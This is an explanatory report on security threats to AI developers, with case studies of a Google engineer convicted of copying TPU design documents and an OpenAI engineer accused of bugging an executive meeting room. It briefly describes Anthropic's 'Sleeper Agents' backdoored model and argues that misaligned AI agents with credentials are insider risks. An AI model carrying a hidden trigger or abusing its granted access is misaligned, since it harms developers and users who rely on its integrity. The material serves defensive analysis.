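# Insider and outsider attacks on AI developers, and how the developers organise their security

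## What attackers want from an AI developer, and what makes one of them an insider

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend very large sums on a small number of models, and much of what this money buys is information that a thief can copy. Security at an AI developer means protecting that information, and the machines and people that produce it, from theft, tampering and disruption. Attackers may be outsiders, such as criminal groups, competitors, foreign intelligence services and hobbyists, or insiders, who have a badge and a password that the company issued. The field takes most of its vocabulary from ordinary computer security and counter-espionage, but it has some problems of its own, because a single file can hold the product of years of work and a short conversation can reveal the method behind it.

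### What there is to take

The best-known target is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. The thief can also fine-tune the model (train it further for a new purpose) without doing their own research, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, points out (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and the file is so large that moving it out takes time and leaves traces.

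Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how that make models better. They include new model designs, ways of choosing training data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it faster or more cheaply. A thief who obtains an insight can use it in every model they build afterwards, although they don't get a finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

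Such methods are valuable because they reduce the computing a model needs. According to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods alone halved the computing needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of about 2.8 a year. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with a tenth of the computing or less. That figure calls for caution because DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief without chips, data and engineers can make little direct use of a stolen method, but can sell it to somebody who has them.

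Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and because some are very short. Experts the RAND team consulted thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The team saw no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company's most important secrets may also be hard to protect.

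Source code contains many of these insights in working form. Attackers can also use it to break into a developer's network, because the systems that assemble and test the code often have broad access to the rest of the network and use components written by strangers. In December 2022, attackers replaced one component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models, with a malicious copy that stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

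An attacker may want to copy a developer's training data, which took money and skill to assemble. An attacker may also want to poison the data by planting material in it that makes the resulting model misbehave.

A developer's computing power is valuable in itself because advanced chips are scarce and expensive. An intruder who controls the developer's machines can run a stolen model on them, train another, or stop the company's work. Customers' data interests fraudsters, blackmailers, competitors and spies because people and firms type contracts, program code and personal troubles into chatbots.

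Finally, private conversations reveal plans, unreleased results and disagreements among the people in charge, and a technical meeting can give away an insight just as a stolen document can. Gathering such information doesn't take much equipment. In experiments published in 2016 by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to pick up sensitive information by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half took less than fifteen minutes.

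### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort the harms by whether the attacker has damaged confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means that those entitled to use it can do so when they need to. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from a foundation for open-source software security, defines all three this way.

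Copying a model's weights breaks confidentiality. The original stays where it was and works as before, so the company may notice nothing.

The standard AI example of an attack on integrity is a model with a hidden trigger. In "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic researchers produced a model that inserted security flaws into the code it wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. Because the researchers built the flaw in on purpose, the experiment is evidence that such a change can survive inspection, but not that an attacker has made one in a commercial product.

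An attack on availability can cause a large loss even if nothing is stolen. For example, an employee might delete the code or the saved progress of a training run, or an intruder might lock staff out of their computers.

The RAND study of insights deals almost entirely with confidentiality. Its ratings of threats are therefore a poor guide to sabotage.

### Access makes the insider

Security agencies use "insider" more broadly than everyday speech, where it means an employee. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) includes any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* gives staff, contractors, vendors, custodians and repair workers as examples. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions under *insider*, one of which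 uses "entity" instead of "person". It describes an entity inside the security perimeter that has authority to use a system and uses it in a way that those who granted the authority did not approve.

For an AI developer, the workable definition of an insider is anyone, or any AI agent, that has been given access by an organisation and does harm with it, on purpose or not. An insider need not be an employee. CISA's *Insider Threats 101* (2024) lists malice, complacency and accident as possible causes of the harm. An outsider is an attacker who starts with no more access than the public or a customer has.

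Intent still matters for prevention. Malicious insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, often over a dismissal or a missed promotion or bonus. CISA also lists people who take proprietary data because they wrongly believe it will advance their careers, a motive that fits a field where rivals compete hard for researchers.

A recruited or coerced insider works for someone else. An intelligence service may pay, persuade or seduce an employee. It may also talk the employee into a small breach of the rules, tell them afterwards that it was a serious offence, and threaten to report it unless they keep cooperating. The slowest method Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe is to train an agent to be a strong job candidate and let the company hire them. A safe way to report the pressure may do more than the threat of prosecution, which does little to deter a person already under threat from someone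 else.

A careless insider can cause harm without meaning to, for example by mistyping an email address, losing a storage device, or holding a secure door open for a stranger. AI researchers also face a subtler risk because their profession values open discussion. At a conference dinner, a friendly questioner can draw out a technical detail that the researcher never thought of as secret. The twenty specialists in the RAND study repeatedly put attacks through people at the top of their concerns. This is the judgement of a small panel, gathered mainly at a workshop in May 2025, and is not based on a count of actual incidents.

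Many attackers fit the plain picture of employee or stranger badly:

- **Contractors, suppliers and cloud staff** are insiders once the developer gives them access. A cloud provider's technicians may be able to reach research code although the developer has never interviewed them. Their own weaknesses count too: the attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management used credentials stolen from a subcontractor.
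- **Former employees** keep what they know after they hand back the laptop, and may not realise that some of it belongs to the company. CISA's "has or had" covers them.
- **Paying customers** are outsiders, even though they use the model every day. Each answer carries a little information about the model that produced it. Researchers have recovered one internal component of OpenAI models through ordinary paid access, and a competitor can attempt distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another. Experts differ widely on how much of a model's weights anyone could reconstruct from its answers.
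- **An outsider with a stolen password** remains an outsider, since nobody at the company granted the access. To the company's computers, though, the intruder looks like the employee who owns the password, and only unusual behaviour gives the difference away.
- **AI agents**, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own, are insiders when they hold company credentials. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that such agents meet both parts of the usual test, authorised access and harmful action, while most American government rules on insiders mention only persons. CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026, but the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

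### Why the distinction matters for defence

A company can defend against outsiders by putting up barriers and repairing the holes in them. The US National Security Agency warned in September 2026 that attackers were using AI to automate break-ins (NSA, 2026). It named familiar weaknesses, namely software without the latest corrections (patches), weak login checks and badly configured systems, and recommended basic maintenance as the remedy. Installing a patch closes the hole to every intruder who relied on it, without taking anything away from the staff.

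A researcher who trains models needs access to the code and often to the models themselves. The company can't remove that access without stopping the work, so it can only narrow the access, monitor how the researcher uses it, and make sure misuse has consequences. Monitoring is difficult because nearly everything an insider does is also something an honest colleague does. Mika Aalto, head of Hoxhunt, a company that sells security products, illustrates the difficulty in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* by comparing insiders to "needles in boxes of needles".

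Insider and outsider attacks overlap in practice. The specialists in the RAND study judged that even an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 could feasibly exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems or deceive staff. These attacks succeed because of the defender's lapses, so a careless insider often lets the outsider in. This is one reason why NIST describes security as a mixture that may include deterrence, prevention, detection and recovery, with no single central barrier.

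Four measures recur throughout the field.

**Least privilege** is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. In a stricter form, administrator rights require a stated reason and expire automatically after a limited time. The rule limits the damage from a malicious employee, a stolen password or a faulty AI agent, but it also means more requests and more waiting.

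**Data loss prevention** software detects sensitive files leaving the company's systems, and can block a suspicious transfer or hold it for review. It works best on files that are easy to recognise, such as labelled documents or very large files. It cannot detect an idea that somebody remembers, or a photograph of a screen taken with a private phone.

**Two-party authorisation** requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as copying a model's weights. Engineers can build the rule into the encryption by splitting a key among several holders, so that none of them can use it alone. An insider then needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

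**Red-teaming** is security testing in which a company hires or employs people to try to break in before a hostile attacker does. The testers may start outside with no access, or with an ordinary employee's account, which shows how far a dishonest employee could get. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked common specifications for such tests second among the most cost-effective priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

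An insider-risk programme combines such controls with staff screening, training and monitoring to prevent and detect harm by insiders. How strict it should be depends on the attackers it is meant to defend against, so RAND grades both attackers and defences on five-step scales.

Public accounts of attacks on AI developers vary greatly in how much detail they give, and companies have reasons to leave things out. The same questions are worth asking about each account: who had access, and to what; what the attacker took or changed; who discovered the attack, how, and how long after it began; and whose job it was to prevent it.

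## Google: an engineer who copied the designs of its AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers into a private online account while he looked for work in China and then founded a company there. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The judge threw out half of the convictions in August and on 1 September sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Because the case went to trial, Google's security staff had to explain in open court how they had missed him.

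### From new employee to founder of a rival

Ding was born in China, earned a master's degree in California and worked for two American chip companies before he joined Google in May 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the machines and the software that controls them.

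He began looking for another job in August 2020, when he started writing to a recruiter in China, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. Several firms turned him down, one because it thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing. He made his first upload on 21 May. In June Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still employed by Google.

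He left Rongshu in spring 2023 and set up his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to sell software for joining thousands of chips into a single machine. In November he presented the company in Beijing to investors invited by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds start-ups. In his slides he cited Google's platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. Prosecutors also alleged that he had got into the programme with a false reference from an email account he had opened in the name of a Google vice-president.

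### How much he took, and when

Reports of the case give totals between 500 files and 14,000 pages, mainly because they count different things. The first indictment, in March 2024, cited more than 500 files, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* still used that figure after the sentencing. By February 2025, when prosecutors expanded the charges, they had counted more than 1,000 files. Their final total was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of these were trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of "more than two thousand pages", which covers only the pages said to contain trade secrets. The Wire China puts the number of those pages at 2,425.

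The dates differ for a similar reason. Ding first copied material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, and prosecutors spoke of an 18-month period ending in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He may therefore have begun in late 2021. He uploaded material to his private account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents from that account to his own computer. He had already signed a statement for Google, on 8 December, that he had destroyed every copy.

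### Why Google's controls raised no alarm

Google had most of the protections that security textbooks recommend. The indictment lists them at length because prosecutors had to show that Google had tried to keep its secrets.

Google had given Ding access to the documents because his work required it, so restricting access did little to stop him. According to the indictment, only staff whose duties related to the documents could open them, while the defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The restrictions did block him from some of the internal documents he tried to open in late December 2023.

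**Device checks and two-step login** keep out strangers with stolen passwords. Ding passed both because he used his own account on a laptop Google had issued to him.

**Data loss prevention** software at Google recognised sensitive files partly by details attached to them, such as their author and the folder they came from. Ding copied the files' contents into new files and uploaded those instead. A member of Google's security team testified that this had removed the details the software relied on.

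**Logging** systems at Google recorded the uploads, but nobody noticed them. Google's staff testified that each day one system captured about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity and another recorded six million uploads and downloads. If that rate held for the whole year, and each document counted as one event, Ding's uploads made up less than one in a million of the events recorded. That volume explains much of why nobody noticed them, but perhaps not all of it. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months. Checking how much each employee sent to a private account might have caught uploads that checking each file missed.

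Google's systems compared where an employee's account logged in with where the employee's badge was scanned, and were meant to alert the security team if the two locations were incompatible. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern to whom he had given his badge scanned it at his Californian office on the 4th, 6th and 8th. The alert was designed to detect this kind of mismatch, but Google did not flag it. The Wire China does not explain why. Cameras filmed the intern, but investigators did not watch the footage until 29 December.

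The intern testified that Ding had not told her about his company. She also said that colleagues often scanned one another's badges after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023. Employees had come to treat the badge as proof of attendance, and scanning a colleague's badge as a favour didn't look like a security breach.

Google nearly caught him that month. On 2 December he uploaded 66 more files to a second private account, and the security team noticed. Some of the files had information about employees, so the team suspected that he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December, when it was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller noticed that Ding's room was dark and that he did not seem to be in the office. Ding denied having another job and signed the statement about destroying his copies, and Fuller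 closed the case.

That decision deserves more criticism than the missed uploads, because by then Google had one suspect to investigate rather than six million events a day to check. Its logs already showed the earlier uploads, but it did not search them until three weeks later.

A tip from outside the company about the presentation in Beijing prompted that search. The tip arrived late in December, two days after Ding had resigned by email. Google cut off his network access within about an hour. The next morning he came to the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before the company locked it remotely. Google passed the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

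Nineteen months had passed since the first upload. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". Google detected only the 66 late files on its own. It found the earlier uploads, on which the convictions rest, because somebody else had told it where to look. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* is therefore only partly right to credit the company with detecting the theft.

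### What the documents were worth

Ding took no model weights. The documents described the machines on which Google trains and runs its models, and prosecutors sorted them into seven categories:

- the inner workings of the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs itself
- the design and performance of TPU chips, and of the machines and larger systems built from them
- the software that manages TPUs and shares work among them
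- the design of Google's GPU machines and systems
- the software that manages those GPUs and shares work among them
- a chip component for Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines
- the networking software for that card

These designs matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. Engineers divide the training among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, and software assigns work to each chip. Poor coordination leaves expensive chips idle. A better way of linking chips, like an algorithmic insight, benefits every later model. The designs also had commercial value. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia's chips.

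It is less certain how much the documents would have helped a competitor. Government experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Novak's view is supported to some extent by what one Chinese firm told the recruiter during Ding's job search, which was that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its systems were so self-contained. The documents would probably have saved time for a large company that already had chips and engineers, but Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time, and no longer operates.

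### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). The expanded indictment had fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of documents.

Both offences require a trade secret. Under US law this is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Theft carries up to ten years in prison per count, and the prosecution must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen years, and the prosecution must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit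 a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The judge, Vince Chhabria, held in an earlier ruling that the foreign government need not have ordered or sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

Ding pleaded not guilty, and one of his lawyers told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. His lawyers described the files as personal notes he kept to remember his work, and pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent them to anybody or opened them after uploading them. They also disputed that the documents were trade secrets. Some had no confidentiality notice, some of the information was already public in patents, and the lawyers said Google's own staff did not understand its labelling system.

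The argument about labels matters most to other companies. Poor labelling makes it harder for software to recognise a sensitive file, and it lets a thief's lawyers argue that the owner never protected the file. The jury still found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation. The fact that he had not used the documents was not a complete defence, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is enough for a conviction.

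Chhabria had doubts about the espionage case early on. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. In June 2026 he refused Ding a new trial and found overwhelming evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he overturned the espionage convictions, acquitting Ding of all seven counts.

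The acquittal depended on the order of events. Ding had uploaded the trade secrets by April 2023, but the evidence linking him to the Chinese state came from the following autumn, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state bodies as prospective customers and applied to a government programme that recruits experts from abroad. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to serve Chinese state bodies since May 2022, but Judge Chhabria found too little evidence of this. They also pointed to the download of December 2023, which took place after those contacts. Chhabria replied that they had never presented it to the jury as a separate theft. The ruling leaves open whether Ding hoped to serve Chinese state bodies by the end of 2023, and it does not affect the theft convictions.

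Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, and the defence asked for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Chhabria gave a sentence above the standard range of zero to six months, calling the conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He also imposed two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

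MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October 2026 that Ding is appealing. The US government imposed sanctions that month on five Chinese entities connected with him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The State Department thus treated the case as a foreign policy matter two months after the court found no proof of espionage.

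### Where changing jobs ends and theft begins

Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had followed a common path in Silicon Valley by planning his own company while preparing to leave Google. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over an engineer who was leaving for OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential files. Since 2026, Apple and OpenAI have also been in a legal dispute over staff who changed employer. A company's allegations in such a suit call for some caution, because it also has an interest in discouraging other staff from leaving. Trade-secret theft can lead to a criminal conviction even without a foreign connection. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who left Google's self-driving car project and became an executive at Uber, was sentenced to 18 months for it, according to the Department of Justice. President Trump later pardoned Levandowski, whose sentence was longer than Ding's.

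In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether material on Google's internal website was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. That is a fair summary of where the line usually falls, although a memorised detail can still be a trade secret. Taking documents also does not by itself settle whether trade secrets were stolen. In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*, a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict over engineers who had allegedly taken thousands of files to a competitor. The court held that the former employer had to prove that others could not readily have found out the information by proper means. An engineer who takes only skill and experience to a new job is legally safe, unlike one who copies files in bulk while negotiating with a competitor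 and then lies about it. It is harder to judge the case of a researcher who takes no files but remembers one decisive idea.

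## OpenAI: a recording device in the executive meeting room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is awaiting trial in San Francisco on a charge of secretly recording conversations in a meeting room used by the company's executives. OpenAI's staff found a recorder hidden behind the room's television on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. He faces a single count of intercepting speech, and no charge of spying or of theft of trade secrets, the crime for which a jury convicted Linwei Ding.

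### From a search for meeting rooms to an arrest

Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi citizen who became a US permanent resident in 2020. He studied at MIT and Berkeley and spent five years at Meta before OpenAI hired him in July 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. He was also a venture partner at Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and granted him $2.2 million in equity when he joined, according to a court filing that CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* summarises.

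In the prosecutors' account, Alfozan began in August 2026 by asking an AI assistant that OpenAI provides to its staff which meeting rooms held six or more people, where the company's leaders met and where outside partners usually met, as Gioino reports in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026). He also searched repeatedly for OpenAI's meetings with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September. Alfozan looked for information about the visit and later asked for internal background on it, such as Slack messages. These details come from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays the Financial Times and identifies the assistant as OpenAI's Codex. He also opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

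Only executives and their assistants could book the room where staff found the recorder, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. Cameras elsewhere in the office filmed him near the room on ten days in September, including the 28th, when he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder around that date, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows who installed the recorder.

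Staff found the recorder two days later, during what Antena 3 described as a routine check. OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The company said it had used its own AI product to work out who had planted the device. It has not explained how, and it has a commercial interest in crediting its product. The complaint relies mainly on camera footage and computer logs.

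By 5 October the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television at 1:20 that afternoon. Staff had found the recorder five days earlier, so a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* and Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) must be wrong to describe this as footage of him planting it. The same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff searched it, found his wallet, his identity card and a second circuit board of the same make as the one in the recorder, and took the board away. He then reported several things stolen from the bag, but the board was not on the list that Gioino quotes.

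OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest. He, his wife and their baby son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. A court unsealed the complaint on 13 October.

### The dispute over bail

Most of the evidence made public since then came out in arguments over whether to jail him until his trial. In a memorandum of 18 October, prosecutors said that his phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. They also cited notes suggesting that he planned to collect his devices before leaving the company. They wrote that the investigation might lead to "additional serious charges", according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

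Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused bail the next day. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set and had promised not to issue Alfozan travel documents. Tse said the offer read like "a complete blank check" and asked whether Alfozan would be risking anything of his own (Metz and Mekelburg, *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*). Alfozan's wife and son had left the country on 10 October on tickets bought by a Saudi officer.

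The defence answered most of this. The officer was the wife's brother-in-law, and she could not legally stay beyond 12 October because her work authorisation had ended. Alfozan was about to start parental leave, and his first lawyer, William Pernik, said the family's flight was "prepaid" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). Alfozan also had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, which would have given him a reason to come back. His lawyers said the electronics in his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

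Instead, he appeared in court on 6 November and pleaded not guilty. On 17 November the case came before Vince Chhabria, the judge who had presided over Ding's trial. Chhabria set this trial for 20 January 2027 and said he was worried that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

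That week prosecutors conceded in court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. Alfozan's lawyers cited the admission in a new request for release. Prosecutors replied on 23 November with their most damaging evidence so far, more than 160 hours of recordings from his personal laptop. Tse released him the next day anyway, remarking that the case before him was not at that point a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He set a $1 million bond, with Alfozan paying half and three old friends guaranteeing the rest. Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

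The decision is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because the main question was whether he would turn up for trial. In October a foreign government offered to carry the whole financial risk, but under the November terms he and his friends carry it. Prosecutors asked a judge on 25 November to send him back to jail, arguing that his Saudi ties still gave him a reason to flee. KQED reported that the hearing on their motion was due on 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition. The defence plans to ask for a later trial date.

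### Two days of recording, or three weeks

The October complaint described an attempt that may have failed. It concerned one recorder that had been in place for about two days and had no readable file on it. Gioino noted at the time that nobody knew whether it had captured any conversation.

The November filing alleges much more extensive recording. Prosecutors now say that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings within three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also accuse him of photographing a confidential document setting out the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company. At the hearing on 24 November, the prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI. The hours of audio and the number of files therefore overstate the number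 of meetings, and some of the audio may be unrelated to the company.

A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could not have captured 160 hours. It may have been in the room earlier than OpenAI concluded, or Alfozan may have removed it and put it back, most recently on 28 September. There may also have been several recorders, which would fit the photographs on his phone. Cameras filmed him near the room on ten days, which fits any of these explanations. A trial may establish which is correct, and the answer affects how much OpenAI has to assume it lost.

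According to the motion of 25 November, investigators found AI-generated transcripts of some of the recordings, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content. Listening to 160 hours of audio would take one person four working weeks. A spy who bugged a room used to need people to listen to the tapes, which limited how much was worth recording. With automatic transcription, one person can record everything and search the text afterwards.

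### Why the charge is interception

Alfozan faces one count under the Wiretap Act, the federal law against secretly intercepting other people's communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the Chinese news site ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Using a device to intercept speech, or trying to, is an offence under the Act, so prosecutors could bring the charge in October without a readable recording.

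The count is also easier to prove than those Ding faced, because prosecutors don't have to show that anything on the recordings was a trade secret. OpenAI may therefore avoid the kind of public argument that Google went through about what was secret and how well the company had guarded it.

A conviction would not establish that OpenAI lost anything of value or that a foreign state was involved, though officials have talked as though the case were about both. When the complaint became public, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that Alfozan had hidden the recorder to capture discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. The Department of Justice has not charged Alfozan with secretly working for another government, a charge it brought in 2020 against three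 men, two of them former Twitter employees, whom it accused of acting for Saudi Arabia.

More charges remain possible. Parker told the court on 24 November that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, and according to the motion filed the next day, many of the recorded discussions may contain trade secrets. These statements are hard to reconcile with what prosecutors had said a week earlier, but they don't directly contradict it. Having a recording that contains a trade secret isn't necessarily theft, which also depends on what the person intended to do with it.

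### What the Saudi contacts show

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May that the kingdom needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", meaning he agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares had vested (become his to keep). In October he wrote to a member of the royal family about joining Echelon, an AI start-up founded by Prince Khalid bin Bader, who is also a partner at Raed. According to the prosecutors, he was also in touch with the communications ministry in August and September, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Alswaha came to San Francisco in September and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted.

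The defence says the government has produced no evidence that Alfozan worked for Saudi intelligence, and portrays him as nothing worse than an overly curious tinkerer. David Rizk, his current lawyer, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that Rizk's release request called the idea that Alfozan was a Saudi agent "speculation". Pernik had earlier urged people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality.

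Many of these contacts have an ordinary explanation. Alfozan worked for a Riyadh investment firm, had said on a podcast that he wanted to return to Saudi Arabia eventually, and was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. A man in that position would know officials and investors at home whether or not he was spying for them. The consulate's offer doesn't prove much either, since governments help their citizens in foreign jails.

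His searches are more suspicious, because he was looking for internal information about OpenAI's dealings with the ministry while in contact with the minister. That information would have been useful to a foreign government, but also to an engineer planning his next job or investment. Prosecutors leave the motive open, writing that he may have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. They have not shown that anybody asked him for recordings or received one. If they can prove that he recorded dozens of meetings and sorted the transcripts, the defence will need to explain why a tinkerer would do that.

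### What an employee's badge gave him

Unlike Ding, whose job entitled him to open the documents he copied, Alfozan had no right to hear what executives said in that room. His job gave him access to the building and an account on the internal AI assistant. He was an insider at OpenAI, but in relation to those meetings he was closer to an outsider who had already got into the building.

OpenAI had restricted access to the room, but a rule about who may book a room doesn't physically keep other people out. A stricter approach is to give the room its own lock and record everyone who opens the door. This is inconvenient in an office where people move between meetings all day, so it makes sense only for a few rooms, such as one where executives brief government officials.

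The AI assistant is the newer problem. An employee who wanted to know where the leadership met used to have to ask around, and a colleague might have wondered why. An assistant connected to calendars, documents and chat can work out the answer in seconds from details that are harmless individually. The usual safeguard is to let the assistant use only material that the person asking can already open. This would keep it from quoting a confidential memo to the wrong person, but it would not necessarily stop it from using calendars that everyone can see to work out where the leadership meets.

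The assistant also keeps a record of the questions it is asked, so Alfozan's are now evidence against him. Asking a colleague in person would have left no record. It is unclear whether his questions could have served as a warning. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the searches had attracted attention before staff found the recorder, but had received no answer when her article appeared. Searching for a six-person room is routine for engineers. Repeated questions about one foreign ministry are more unusual, but the only Saudi employee might well have had a good reason to ask them, and a company that treats nationality as a warning sign will wrong many honest people. It would be fairer to restrict what the assistant reveals about executives' meetings, and to review a person's searches only after something else has raised suspicion.

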